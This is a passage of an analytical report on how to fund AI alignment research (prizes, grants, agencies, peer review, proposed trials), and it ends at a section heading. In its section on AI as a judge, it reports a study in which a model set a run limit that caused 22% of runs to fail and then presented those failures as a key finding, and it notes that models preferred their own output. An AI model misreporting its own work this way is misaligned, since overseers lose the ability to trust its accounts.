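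Staged prizes mainly solve the cash problem. In the first Manchester Prize, ten finalists got £100,000 each to develop their work before one of them won £1 million, according to the UK government's *British AI pioneers share £1 million in prizes*. In the £2 million example, an advance of £100,000 would cut a university group's possible loss from £150,000 to £50,000. However, the funder again has to choose whom to support, though it can base the choice on early results.

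Stages also let a funder change a target that entrants have learned to game, but a team that has spent a year on the old target will feel much as Harrison did. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a contest with a fixed deadline can have a vaguer goal than one that pays the first team to reach a fixed objective. A funder could therefore announce from the start that it will pay for the best work at each deadline and revise the question between deadlines.

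Proofs are the hardest prize target to game. A prize could offer £500,000 for a theorem showing that, under stated conditions, an honest debater can always expose a tangled argument, and the same sum for a proof that this is impossible. A proof checker would settle most disputes about who had won.

Proving the theorem could still be of little use if its conditions didn't describe real models. Safeguarded AI had the same difficulty with its specifications, and ARC's later work shows how hard it can be just to state an alignment question formally. AI systems can now prove hard theorems, so a company with enough computing power might claim the £500,000 in a few days. That would be fine if the public wanted the answer, but it wouldn't support many academics. Finding a theorem worth proving would be the scarcer skill, and a funder can't write a checkable target for it. The funder would have to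 pay for that work with a grant or trust a judge to assess it.

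## Which way of funding produces more science for the money?

Funders usually defend their methods by counting what their researchers produced. According to AAU (2026), an association of American research universities, the energy agency ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which have produced 1,240 patents and over 8,800 journal articles. That is one patent for every $3.4 million, but this figure doesn't show how many of the patents the same teams would have filed without ARPA-E.

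Grant winners might have produced much of their work without the grant, because funders choose strong applicants. Suppose a strong group would publish 10 papers in five years without a grant and 11 with one, while a weaker group would publish six without one. If the funder picks the strong group, it will publish five more papers than the weaker group, but only one of those five will be due to the grant.

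Economists therefore try to estimate what the winners would have done without the money. They can match winners with similar researchers who had other funding, compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, or look for cases where chance gave one field more money than another. They have used these methods to answer quite different questions about funding, and only some of the answers help a government choose between an agency, a council and a prize.

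### Room to fail

In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them. They thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, was almost certain to fail and advised him to drop it. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, had strong evidence that it worked within four years, and shared a Nobel Prize in 2007 for the resulting techniques. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

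Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, asked whether more forgiving funding leads to more work of this kind. They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private organisation that typically appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once and lets them change direction freely. An ordinary NIH grant at the time lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project. HHMI ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% at the second, and recent achievements clearly affected renewal only at the second. Scientists who were not renewed got two more years of funding to wind down.

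The economists compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 early-career prizewinners in the same fields who relied mainly on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. HHMI appointments raised the number of papers by 39%, the number of papers among the most cited 5% by 55%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 97%. The difference appeared only after four or five years, so an evaluation after three years would have missed it.

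Matching can't rule out that HHMI's judges spotted people who were about to do something new anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment, which would be surprising if HHMI had just picked the ablest people. But the same scientists published 39% more papers overall, so the proportion of flops may hardly have changed. The keywords on their papers are better evidence. HHMI scientists' new keywords overlapped with their old ones about 10% less than the prizewinners' did, which suggests that they did move to new subjects.

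HHMI scientists also had generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists. A funder that wants many papers therefore has no reason to copy HHMI, but it might if it wants a few very influential papers and can find enough exceptional people. AISI's Alignment Project takes nearly the opposite approach to HHMI by paying monthly in arrears against milestones, which might not suit a theorist pursuing an idea that is unlikely to work.

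### Either side of the cut-off

The economists Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011) avoided much of the matching problem by comparing applicants who narrowly won NIH grants with those who narrowly missed out. NIH mostly funds applications in order of their review scores, so applicants just above and below the cutoff are probably much alike, and later differences between them are mainly due to the grant. Using applications for standard grants from 1980 to 2000, they found that a grant of about $1.7 million led to one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of 7%.

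According to Jacob and Lefgren, many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere, so their estimate compares an NIH grant with other funding rather than with no funding. It therefore doesn't mean that NIH paid $1.7 million for a paper. The estimate also applies only to applicants near the cut-off, and an outstanding proposal might have gained more or less.

*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, a recent British study, found something similar when it compared matched winners and losers of early-career medical awards. The two groups did not differ significantly in papers or citations, but the winners later raised considerably more research income. An award may therefore help a scientist win further funding without making them more productive, at least on these measures.

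Alignment researchers can also get funding from private donors, who expect to give well over £1 billion to AI safety in 2026. A government grant may add very little research if it goes to a group those donors would have funded anyway, and should add more if it goes to a complexity theorist they have never heard of.

### Lucky years for cancer research

Jacob and Lefgren's study of applicants can miss part of the effect of research money. If a rejected scientist gets a foundation's money instead, another researcher goes without it, and the study doesn't track that loss. Their result therefore doesn't show that research money barely matters. Measuring the full effect requires looking at a whole area of research.

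In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) studied 153,076 NIH grants made between 1980 and 2005. NIH has a separate review committee for each scientific area, and each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, merges the committees' rankings and funds proposals from the top down. Suppose ten equally good proposals lie close to the cancer institute's cut-off, five on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology, and the institute can fund five. Each area should win two and a half grants on average. If tumour physiology wins three, it gets a windfall of half a grant, or about $800,000 at the average grant size.

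The economists used such windfalls to estimate how extra money affected companies' patents. An extra $10 million for an area produced 2.7 more private patents, or roughly one for every two to three grants, after allowing for any company research that the public money displaced. That works out at $3.7 million per patent, close to the $3.4 million for ARPA-E, but the two figures aren't comparable. The NIH figure is based on an estimate of the extra patents companies obtained because of the grants, while the ARPA-E figure is based on a count of its own teams' patents.

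Half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had funded. Counting only cancer patents would therefore have missed much of the benefit of cancer research. Alignment grants may have equally large side effects, but a funder might not want all of them, since some would make models more capable without making them safer.

The benefits also arrive slowly. Twenty years after an award, fewer than 5% of NIH grants had produced research cited by a patent on an approved drug. If alignment has a deadline, a funder can't wait that long to find out whether it chose the right funding method.

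### The agency's start-ups

None of these studies covers funding in which a programme director designs the programme and can stop projects. The best evidence on that approach comes from ARPA-E. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 1,287 young American clean-technology companies, including 25 that ARPA-E funded in 2010. It compared these 25 with companies that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly encouraged, companies funded by another office in the energy department, and the rest of the industry.

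ARPA-E's companies filed patents at about twice the rate of similar firms, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 3.2 times, after adjusting for age, technology, earlier patents and earlier investment. Neither the encouraged losers nor the other office's companies had this advantage. In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, a related study of nearly 4,000 of the department's awards, Goldstein and Narayanamurti found that the odds of producing both a paper and a patent were at least five times higher for ARPA-E's awards than for similar ones.

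ARPA-E's companies did no better than similar firms at surviving, finding a buyer or raising venture capital. But there were only 25 of them, and the estimate for venture capital ranged from 0.7 to 5.1 times the usual amount, so the comparison could have missed a large benefit. ARPA-E's companies did much better than the encouraged applicants that were turned down, which raised about a tenth as much as other comparable firms.

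Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E made its companies more inventive or chose companies that were already inventive. More than half had a patent before the award. ARPA-E likes to publicise its teams' patents, and its directors may have encouraged companies to file more, so part of the increase could come from more filing rather than more invention. A government that wants alignment research also has little use for patents. Goldstein said in a University of Cambridge announcement of the results that there was no evidence that the ARPA model would work well as a general science fund.

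### Faster horses or new ideas

A US Air Force small-business programme offers unusually good evidence on who should set the topic of research. The programme traditionally asked for specific products, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From 2018 it also ran "Open" competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. Three evaluators scored proposals in the same way for both kinds of competition, so *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) could compare firms on either side of the award cut-off in each. Its main sample was 2,283 firms that had never won such an award.

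| Later outcome | Average for all firms | Effect of winning an Open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | About 17% | Up 11.4 percentage points | No increase |
| Venture capital | About 7% | Up 12 points | No increase |
| Patent | About 11% | Up 8.9 points | No increase |
| Another award from the programme | Not given here | No effect | Increase |

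The conventional awards mostly helped firms win more awards. Howell and colleagues conclude that freedom to choose the topic has an effect of its own, and they think it lets firms offer technology that the Air Force didn't know existed. The Open competitions may also have drawn livelier companies, since their applicants were younger and more often from places like Silicon Valley. But Open awards helped firms that had previously applied to the conventional competitions too, and conventional awards led to more patents when the topic was less specific.

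This is the most convincing of the studies, although Jason Rathje, who co-wrote it, worked for the Air Force. It applies less directly to alignment because the Open firms were often adapting products they already hoped to sell to civilians, and a later contract showed that the military wanted the result. A theorist working on debate has no civilian product and no customer. The finding still gives a funder reason to state the problem broadly, as AISI did when it invited ideas outside its own list, and it counts against an order to spend everything on one approach, such as interpretability.

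### An agency, a council or a prize?

| Comparison | What differed | What it can tell a government |
|---|---|---|
| HHMI and NIH scientists | Length of grant, tolerance of failure, freedom to change project, size of budget | How a council might write its grants |
| NIH applicants near the cut-off | Winning or losing one grant | Whether a grant adds to what other funders would pay for |
| NIH research areas | Amount of money | Whether to spend more, but not how |
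| ARPA-E start-ups and others | An agency award, another award or none | Something about agencies, if selection doesn't explain the result |
| Air Force firms | Who set the topic | Whether a call should be open or directed |

No known study compares an agency, a peer-review council and a prize working on the same problem. Only the ARPA-E work compares one of the three with an alternative funder, which was another government office, not a peer-review council. The farm machinery study compared prizes with no prizes.

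The HHMI and ARPA-E results also seem to conflict. HHMI did well by leaving scientists alone for five years, while ARPA-E may have done well with quarterly reports and the power to cancel projects. The type of work could explain this, since a new battery has a target cost, unlike a new line of biology. That would fit the economic model in which scientists should have freedom early in a line of research and direction near the end. But both funders also chose their people carefully, which could account for much of both results.

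Most current experiments test how to choose proposals, not how to fund the research afterwards. *A year in metascience* (2025) describes trials by the UK Metascience Unit, a small government team that studies research funding. In one trial, applicants reviewed each other's proposals, which made decisions 53 to 65% faster than in typical UKRI calls and saved about three months. The unit also tested lotteries among proposals near the cut-off, but judged the evidence too weak to call them a highly effective tool.

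The government has since tripled its investment in the unit to £49 million and plans to have every UKRI council use applicants as reviewers, according to *UK Government boosts investment in metascience* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI). RoRI runs similar experiments with several funders. Stafford (2026) describes one, with UKRI as the lead participant, that tests whether a funder's own staff can predict which proposals are least likely to succeed.

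Faster decisions would help in a field that changes as quickly as alignment. But a council could adopt all these reforms and still not know whether an ARPA-style agency would have produced more science with the same money.

### What counts as output in alignment?

Suppose one group proves that debate can't be repaired, and another publishes a popular test of whether models lie. The proof is useful because it lets researchers stop working on debate, but it may get few citations for the same reason. The test may get thousands because every company reports its score, even if models soon learn to recognise the test. A funder that counted citations would back the second group next time.

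Papers are also a poor measure because companies don't have to publish what they find, and AI has made papers much easier to write. Patents are worse, because a safety method does the most good if every company can use it for free.

A better measure would be the judgement of alignment researchers who read the finished work without knowing who paid for it. They could score how much each result should change what a well-informed colleague believes or works on, so that a convincing failure could score as highly as a success. HHMI asks scientists seeking renewal to submit only their five best papers, and an alignment funder could ask for just one result. The readers should come from different camps, perhaps three theorists, three people who experiment on frontier models and three who work on control.

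Readers can misjudge papers, for instance by overrating well-written ones, so the funder should also record whether anyone replicated each result and whether AISI or a company used it within two years.

### A trial AISI could run

With that measure, AISI and UKRI could test an important difference between agencies and councils, which is how they treat researchers after the award:

1. They run two rounds of an alignment call, a year apart, offering £150,000 for a year's work.
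2. Reviewers remove the proposals that aren't worth funding. From the rest, a computer picks 264 at random over the two rounds and puts half in each of two groups. Teams must agree in advance to join either one.
3. Teams in the hands-off group get their money in advance and can change direction without asking.
4. Eight programme directors manage the other group. They set milestones, and can stop a project and give its remaining money to another in the group.
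5. Nine readers score the best result from each project, including the stopped ones, so that a director can't raise the average by dropping failures.

The number 264 comes from *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023), which calculated how large a trial of funding lotteries would have to be. A trial of that size would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations in the scores. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.

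Readers disagree, however, and their disagreement blurs real differences between projects. When applicants reviewed each other for UKRI, the consistency of their average score was 0.4 with three reviewers and 0.7 with nine, on a scale from 0 to 1. If readers of finished alignment work were about as consistent, the smallest true difference that a trial could reliably detect, in standard deviations, would be:

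| Funded projects | Three readers each | Nine readers each |
|---|---|---|
| 60, as in the Alignment Project's first round | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| 264 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 600 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

With a difference of 0.48, a typical project in the better group would outperform about 68% of those in the other. A good director will improve all 16 or 17 of their projects. If that made projects under the same director even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the smallest detectable difference would rise from 0.48 to about 0.56. A trial with only one director would mostly test that person's ability.

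The grants would cost £39.6 million, about one and a half times the Alignment Project's first round, but they would pay for research the government wants anyway. Paying readers £400 a reading would add £950,000. AISI should charge the directors' salaries to their own group, since a council could spend that money on more grants.

The trial would provide little evidence about breakthroughs. If one hands-off project in 100 produced a breakthrough and directors doubled that rate, a trial would need about 6,200 projects to detect the difference reliably. The trial also wouldn't test how directors choose projects or design programmes, which may matter more than how they manage them.

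Prizes need a separate trial, because a prize is open to everyone and AISI can't assign teams to it. AISI could instead assign questions. It might write 42 questions with checkable answers, offer prizes for half and grants for the other half, and compare how many in each half had been answered after two years. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share answered from 30% to 70%, but would probably miss a smaller one. AISI should also count what the losing entrants spent, or prizes will look cheaper than they are. The result would apply only to questions with checkable answers, which leaves out much of alignment.

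The main obstacle is time. If the first call opened in early 2027, the readers would finish with the second round around the end of 2029, which is later than Geoffrey Irving's shorter forecast for superintelligence. The lottery trial that Stafford and colleagues imagined for a British health funder would be far slower, taking over seven years to make enough awards and about 17 to measure the benefit to patients.

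AISI could learn something sooner from the round it has already run by asking the 41 teams it turned down at the last stage whether they did the work anyway, and who paid for it. If most of them did the work, the 60 grants probably added less than AISI hoped.

AISI could also run what Stafford and colleagues call a shadow experiment, in which a funder records what another method would have decided but doesn't act on it. Halfway through the 60 grants, a few experienced programme directors could write down which ones they would stop, and AISI would let them all continue. If the directors picked 12, comparing readers' scores at the end would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.9 standard deviations between those projects and the rest. That is a large gap, but a director who wants the power to cancel projects should be able to identify ones that are that much worse.

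## Who can recognise promising alignment research in advance?

Whoever chooses a research project has only a proposal to read, so they need research taste. This is the ability to tell, before the results are in, which problems and approaches will prove worthwhile. A programme director who stops a weak project halfway through has some results to judge it by.

Alignment researchers usually describe research taste as intuition backed by detailed knowledge, and think people acquire it mostly through practice. It covers choosing a problem and many smaller decisions, such as which odd result to follow up and when to drop an idea. The smaller decisions are easier to learn, because researchers often find out within days whether an experiment was well designed. Funders, however, mostly have to judge whether a question is worth asking. Researchers may wait months or years to find out whether theirs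 was, and can easily grow confident in that judgement before they become accurate.

### Two experienced researchers who disagree

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind helped found mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by examining the numbers inside it. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of this work was probably dead, because he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how his team turned instead to "proxy tasks", measurable stand-ins for safety problems that researchers can test on today's models.

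Geoffrey Irving trusts such tests less. He told 80,000 Hours that current AI models can debate for only a few turns before their accuracy declines, whereas people can argue for hours. Experiments on these models therefore miss the conditions he worries about, so he wants mathematical models of superhuman systems as well. He thinks AI may speed up theory more than it speeds up experiments, because a computer can check a proof.

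By Nanda's standard, a theorem about debate would rate poorly if nobody could test it on a current model, whereas Irving would find little reassurance in good results on a current chatbot. Both know the field well, so a funder can't settle the disagreement by hiring someone more experienced. Both also acknowledge that their foresight is limited. Nanda moved away from an aim he had helped popularise, and Irving says his organisation supports a range of approaches because it doesn't know what will work.

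### What accurate scores are worth

Suppose a funder scores 800 proposals and pays for the 60 with the highest scores, roughly the numbers in the Alignment Project's first round. Let r be the correlation between a proposal's score and the true value of the research. It is 0 if the scores are no better than a lottery and 1 if they are perfect. If scores and values both follow a bell curve, the top 7.5% of scores average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the average funded project is 1.9 × r standard deviations above the average proposal in true value.

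At r = 0.2 that is 0.38 standard deviations, which makes the average funded project better than about 65% of the proposals. At r = 0.4 it is 0.75 standard deviations, which makes the average funded project better than about 77%. Attracting more applicants helps much less than judging them better. If the number of proposals doubled to 1,600, the 1.9 would rise only to 2.2.

Averages matter less if a few projects are worth more than all the others combined. Suppose the best eight of the 800 would each produce a breakthrough:

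| Correlation between score and value | Average funded project, in standard deviations above the mean | Breakthroughs funded, out of eight | Chance of funding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 0.6 | 46% |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.4 | 79% |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 2.7 | 97% |

Raising the accuracy from r = 0.2 to 0.4 roughly doubles the number of breakthroughs funded, but the funder still rejects more than five of the eight. With accuracy still at 0.2, it could do nearly as well by making 120 grants of half the size, which would include 2.4 of the breakthroughs. That works only if a team can still make its breakthrough on half the money, which is more plausible for a theorist than for a group that needs frontier models.

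The table's figures also depend on reviewers judging breakthroughs as accurately as other proposals, but NIH's reviewers advised Mario Capecchi to drop the project that later won him a Nobel Prize. If reviewers gave the eight breakthroughs no better scores than other proposals, the funder would pay for only 0.6 of them on average, however accurately reviewers judged the other 792.

### How well panels predict

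*Big names or big ideas* by Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015), the largest study of the question, examined more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, in this study, grants whose peer-review scores were one standard deviation worse than average had 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents building on the work and 19% fewer papers with a high impact. Supporters of peer review took this as vindication.

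Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of those grants had scores too poor to be funded today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants that reviewers had placed in the best 20%, the range in which NIH now has to choose. Within that range, scores explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity, a correlation of about 0.09. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, picking the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only the best 2% of scores stood out, and even among grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

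These results are compatible because scores predict less among grants that reviewers already liked, just as height predicts little about success within a professional basketball team, where everyone is tall. The standard correction for this effect raises the correlation from 0.09 among those grants to about 0.19 across all applications. It assumes that scores and outcomes follow bell curves and that reviewers judge lower-ranked applications equally well. The table's row for 0.2 is therefore a reasonable guess at what an ordinary panel achieves, at least if citations measure value.

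Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give reasons to distrust estimates of how well these scores predict results. NIH sometimes funds applications with slightly worse scores, but it doesn't pick them at random, so they may be better than their scores suggest. It also asks applicants to fix problems that reviewers found. A reviewer who correctly spots a fatal flaw may save the project, and the low score will later look like a mistake. Lindner and Nakamura both worked for the part of NIH that runs its peer review, but their objections are sound. Fang and colleagues mention a bias in the other direction, since newer grants tended to have better scores and benefited from a general rise in citations.

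Disagreement between reviewers also limits how accurate a panel can be. Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 reviewers to assess the same 25 NIH applications, following NIH's procedure, and found no agreement about their quality. That result is extreme, partly because all 25 were strong enough for NIH to fund eventually. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites larger studies that put agreement at 0.18 to 0.37 in nine NSF programmes and 0.38 to 0.55 at the Austrian Science Fund, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A score with a reliability of 0.3 can't correlate above about 0.55 with anything, including the true value of the research.

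Reviewers agree more readily about what to reject than about what to fund. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81 to 82% of the weaker applications but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Chance explains part of this gap, because two reviewers who each reject most applications will often reject the same ones. Surprisingly, pairs with greater expertise agreed no more often than the others.

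Nobody has found an easy cure for disagreement among reviewers. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) searched 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders for possible explanations, including reviewers' experience and expertise and the field of research. Most of the effects were small. A funder can average out individual quirks by using more reviewers, but averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. Nine reviewers who think like Nanda would probably agree with one another more than a mixed panel would, and could still be wrong about theory.

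### Directors who overrule reviewers

ARPA-E's directors treat outside reviews only as advice, so the agency's records show what one person's judgement adds. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, studied 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015 and the results of 165 completed projects. They worked out which proposals each programme would have funded on reviewers' scores alone. In a battery programme with 74 proposals and nine awards, for example, these were the nine proposals with the highest average scores. About half of the completed projects would not have been funded this way.

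Directors gave the reviews some weight. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of funding by 19 percentage points, compared with 47 if the agency had simply followed the ranking. Directors preferred proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and once a proposal had one, a hostile reviewer made little difference. They also seemed to like proposals that reviewers called "creative". Among proposals with three reviewers and the same average score, one use of the word went with a chance of funding about 13 percentage points higher, although the word appeared in only 2% of reviews.

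The projects that ARPA-E's directors funded despite low scores from reviewers did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial interest. If the scores contained useful information and the directors had ignored it, these projects should have done worse. Either the directors noticed something the reviewers had missed, or the scores weren't very informative. Goldstein and Kearney can't tell which, because they have no results for the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down, which might have done better than anything ARPA-E funded.

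The comparison could also have missed a real difference. Rescued projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, but the data are consistent with anything from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. One of the few clear differences was that projects with an especially hostile reviewer were 14 points less likely to lead to a patent application, so a very low score may deserve further review. Nearly all these measures come from the first few years, which is too early to show whether any project changed how people produce or store energy.

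Directors also need less foresight because they can cancel a project or change its budget later, as Goldstein and Kearney describe in *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020). On average, the 165 completed projects they studied ended up with 11% more money and half a year more time than planned, but nobody knows whether directors gave the extra money and time to the right projects.

The evidence for letting directors overrule reviewers is stronger than the evidence that directors choose better. It also comes from energy research, where a director can aim at a target price. A director who funds a proof about debate as an alignment method has to rely on judgment alone for longer.

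### Lotteries and golden tickets

If reviewers can spot weak proposals but can't reliably order the rest, a funder could stop asking them to rank the good ones. Fang and Casadevall argue in *Research Funding* for a modified lottery, in which reviewers pick out the sound proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from among them. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses such a lottery for its Explorer Grants.

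By the earlier calculation, if reviewers pick the best 160 of 800 proposals and the funder draws 60 of them at random, the average funded project at r = 0.2 lies 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.38 under a strict ranking. The expected number of breakthroughs falls from 1.4 to 1.1. The losses are small because the scores are poor predictors. At r = 0.4, the loss in standard deviations would be twice as large. But reviewers save the time they would have spent arguing about the order of the shortlist.

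No known trial compares research funded by lottery with the research reviewers would have chosen, and the UK Metascience Unit judged the evidence for lotteries weak. A lottery seems a sensible way to save time and a fair way to break ties, but it does not help identify breakthroughs.

A golden ticket lets one reviewer fund a proposal whatever the rest of the panel thinks. Suppose three reviewers score a proposed proof about debate at 5, 2 and 2, and all three score a new safety test at 3.5. The test has the higher average, 3.5 to 3, although no reviewer is excited about it. A golden ticket would let the first reviewer fund the proof anyway. That makes sense if a few projects produce most of the value, because the funder then cares more about a proposal's chance of being outstanding than about its likely result. Goldstein and Kearney name the Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations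 as another scheme that relies on individual reviewers to champion proposals.

There seem to be no trial results for golden tickets either. The closest evidence comes from ARPA-E, whose directors favoured proposals with a champion, but the projects they funded without a strong one did just as well in the short term. Champions may still be good at spotting rare successes, but a sample of 165 projects is too small to show whether they are.

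### AI as a judge

AI could in principle read every proposal as closely as the best human reviewer does, at a tiny fraction of the cost. It already does well at one narrow version of the job. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested how well human experts and language models could predict which of two published AI research ideas, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safeguards, had scored higher on standard tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while a model trained on thousands of earlier pairs was right 64% of the time. Models without that training also did no better than chance, though current models are much more capable.

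That result is as much evidence about experts as about AI. A trained model could help a funder choose between two monitoring methods when the same test applies to both. But the task had a known answer, whereas alignment researchers disagree about which tests matter.

Broader judgements of quality are harder. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had developed from the scientists' own papers. AI judges agreed only weakly with the scientists, and telling a model to act as a scientist barely helped. A fairly small model trained on the human ratings did much better and came close to the consistency of human reviewers.

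That is less impressive for a funder than it sounds, because human reviewers agree so little with each other. The scientists also favoured ideas that resembled their own, so a model trained on their ratings would learn that preference and apply it to every application. Alignment also has less training data. Evans had 25,139 sets of ratings from biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, whereas three reviews for each of the Alignment Project's 800 applications would come to 2,400.

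The most recent models have similar weaknesses when they do research themselves. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. On research tasks, they struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. An earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), included a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

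An AI model used to judge grants would have a serious fault if it gave higher scores to its own output. Many applicants now write with AI, and those who used the same model as the judge might gain an advantage unrelated to their ideas. A funder could easily check for this by having several models rewrite the same proposal and seeing whether the scores change.

AI is more dependable at checking finished work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which AI agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. The agents checked studies reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) warns against relying on a single AI reviewer, and reports that a review that also examined a project's underlying files exposed three kinds of failure. An alignment funder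 could sensibly use AI today to rerun a grant-holder's experiments or check a proof, leaving the funder's experts more time to consider whether the result matters.

### A shorter feedback loop

Funders rarely find out whether their judgement is good. Suppose a reviewer is unusually accurate, and their scores correlate with results at 0.4 rather than the usual 0.2. AISI would need results from about 130 proposals the reviewer had scored to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The median ARPA-E reviewer scored six proposals. A programme director may choose only ten or twenty projects, and most of the important results arrive after the director has left.

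AISI could get 130 results much faster by asking for forecasts of individual experiments rather than whole projects. Each of its 60 teams might submit a one-page plan before an experiment, about once every three months. Reviewers, potential programme directors and several AI systems would each forecast the result and rate how much a surprise would matter. After six or seven months, AISI would have enough results to compare the forecasters, and could give more weight to the best ones in its next call. The research sponsors who helped applicants with their proposals could have recorded such forecasts with almost no extra work.

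AISI could also make the first grant a test of the project. Suppose it has enough money to support 60 projects for two years. It could instead start 96, look at them after six months, and continue the best 48 for another 18 months. The total cost is the same:

| Accuracy of the judgement at six months | Projects completed | Average value, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| No check at six months | 60 | 0.38 |
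| r = 0.2, no better than the first scores | 48 | 0.49 |
| r = 0.5 | 48 | 0.72 |

A check with an accuracy of 0.5 would make the average project nearly as good as one chosen at the start by a panel twice as accurate, but a check no better than the original scores would hardly justify completing 12 fewer projects and disrupting 48 teams. So the plan depends on whether six months of work reveals much about an alignment project. It may for a new monitoring method, but a mathematician who has proved nothing by then could be stuck or about to succeed. Few good researchers would leave a secure post for a six-month contract, so AISI would also have to promise the teams it drops some money to wind down, as HHMI does.

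Both schemes reward accurate short-term forecasts. A theorist who forecasts proofs very well and an experimenter who forecasts tests on current models equally well could still disagree about which kind of work will matter once models pass human level. Results that arrive within six months are unlikely to settle that disagreement, so a funder that promotes its best forecasters should choose some from each side.

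## Does new money build a field or relabel an old one?

A funder that can recognise good alignment research still needs people willing to do it. Some researchers already work on alignment, some would have to leave a subject they know well, and others will continue their existing work and describe it in the language of the funding call. Only those who leave another subject make the field larger, and the growth lasts only if they stay. Field formation, the growth of a lasting community with its own posts, students, venues and standards, usually takes much longer than a grant.

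### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated the cost of redirecting scientists to new topics, using the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as his case. Most NIH applicants propose their own topics, but the agency also sets aside money for calls on specific topics. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier publications were to each call, using software that gives more weight to shared terms when they are rare. He then looked at who applied.

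In his model, a scientist applies if the expected gain exceeds the cost of entering. The gain depends on the money available and the number of rivals, and the cost rises with the distance between the call and the scientist's past work. Comparing how strongly applications respond to money and to distance shows how much money would make up for a given distance.

How closely a call matched a scientist's work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call affected the likelihood of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimated that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to make a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity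 of science* (2018), gave the amount as an extra $1 million a year.

A change of one standard deviation in research topic is small. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, Myers gives three possible next projects: a dengue vaccine trial in monkeys, a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, and a new way to track genetic changes in viruses. The three span two standard deviations, yet most people outside virology wouldn't call any of them a change of field. Part of the cost of switching is laboratory equipment, since single items often exceed $100,000. Specialised knowledge and preference probably explain much of the rest.

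The estimate could be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they write topic calls to cover subjects on which NIH has no active grants. If scientists avoid those subjects for reasons the software can't detect, and NIH offers more money to compensate, money will appear to influence their choices less than it does. Congress also asks for calls, often after lobbying by disease charities, and Myers thinks those requests tend to be for subjects with good scientific prospects, which would make the estimate too low.

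Redirecting research can still be worthwhile when it is expensive. The published paper suggests that topic calls may more than repay their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. The working paper had found the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal, so the net benefit looks less settled than the cost of redirection.

### The Alignment Project at NIH prices

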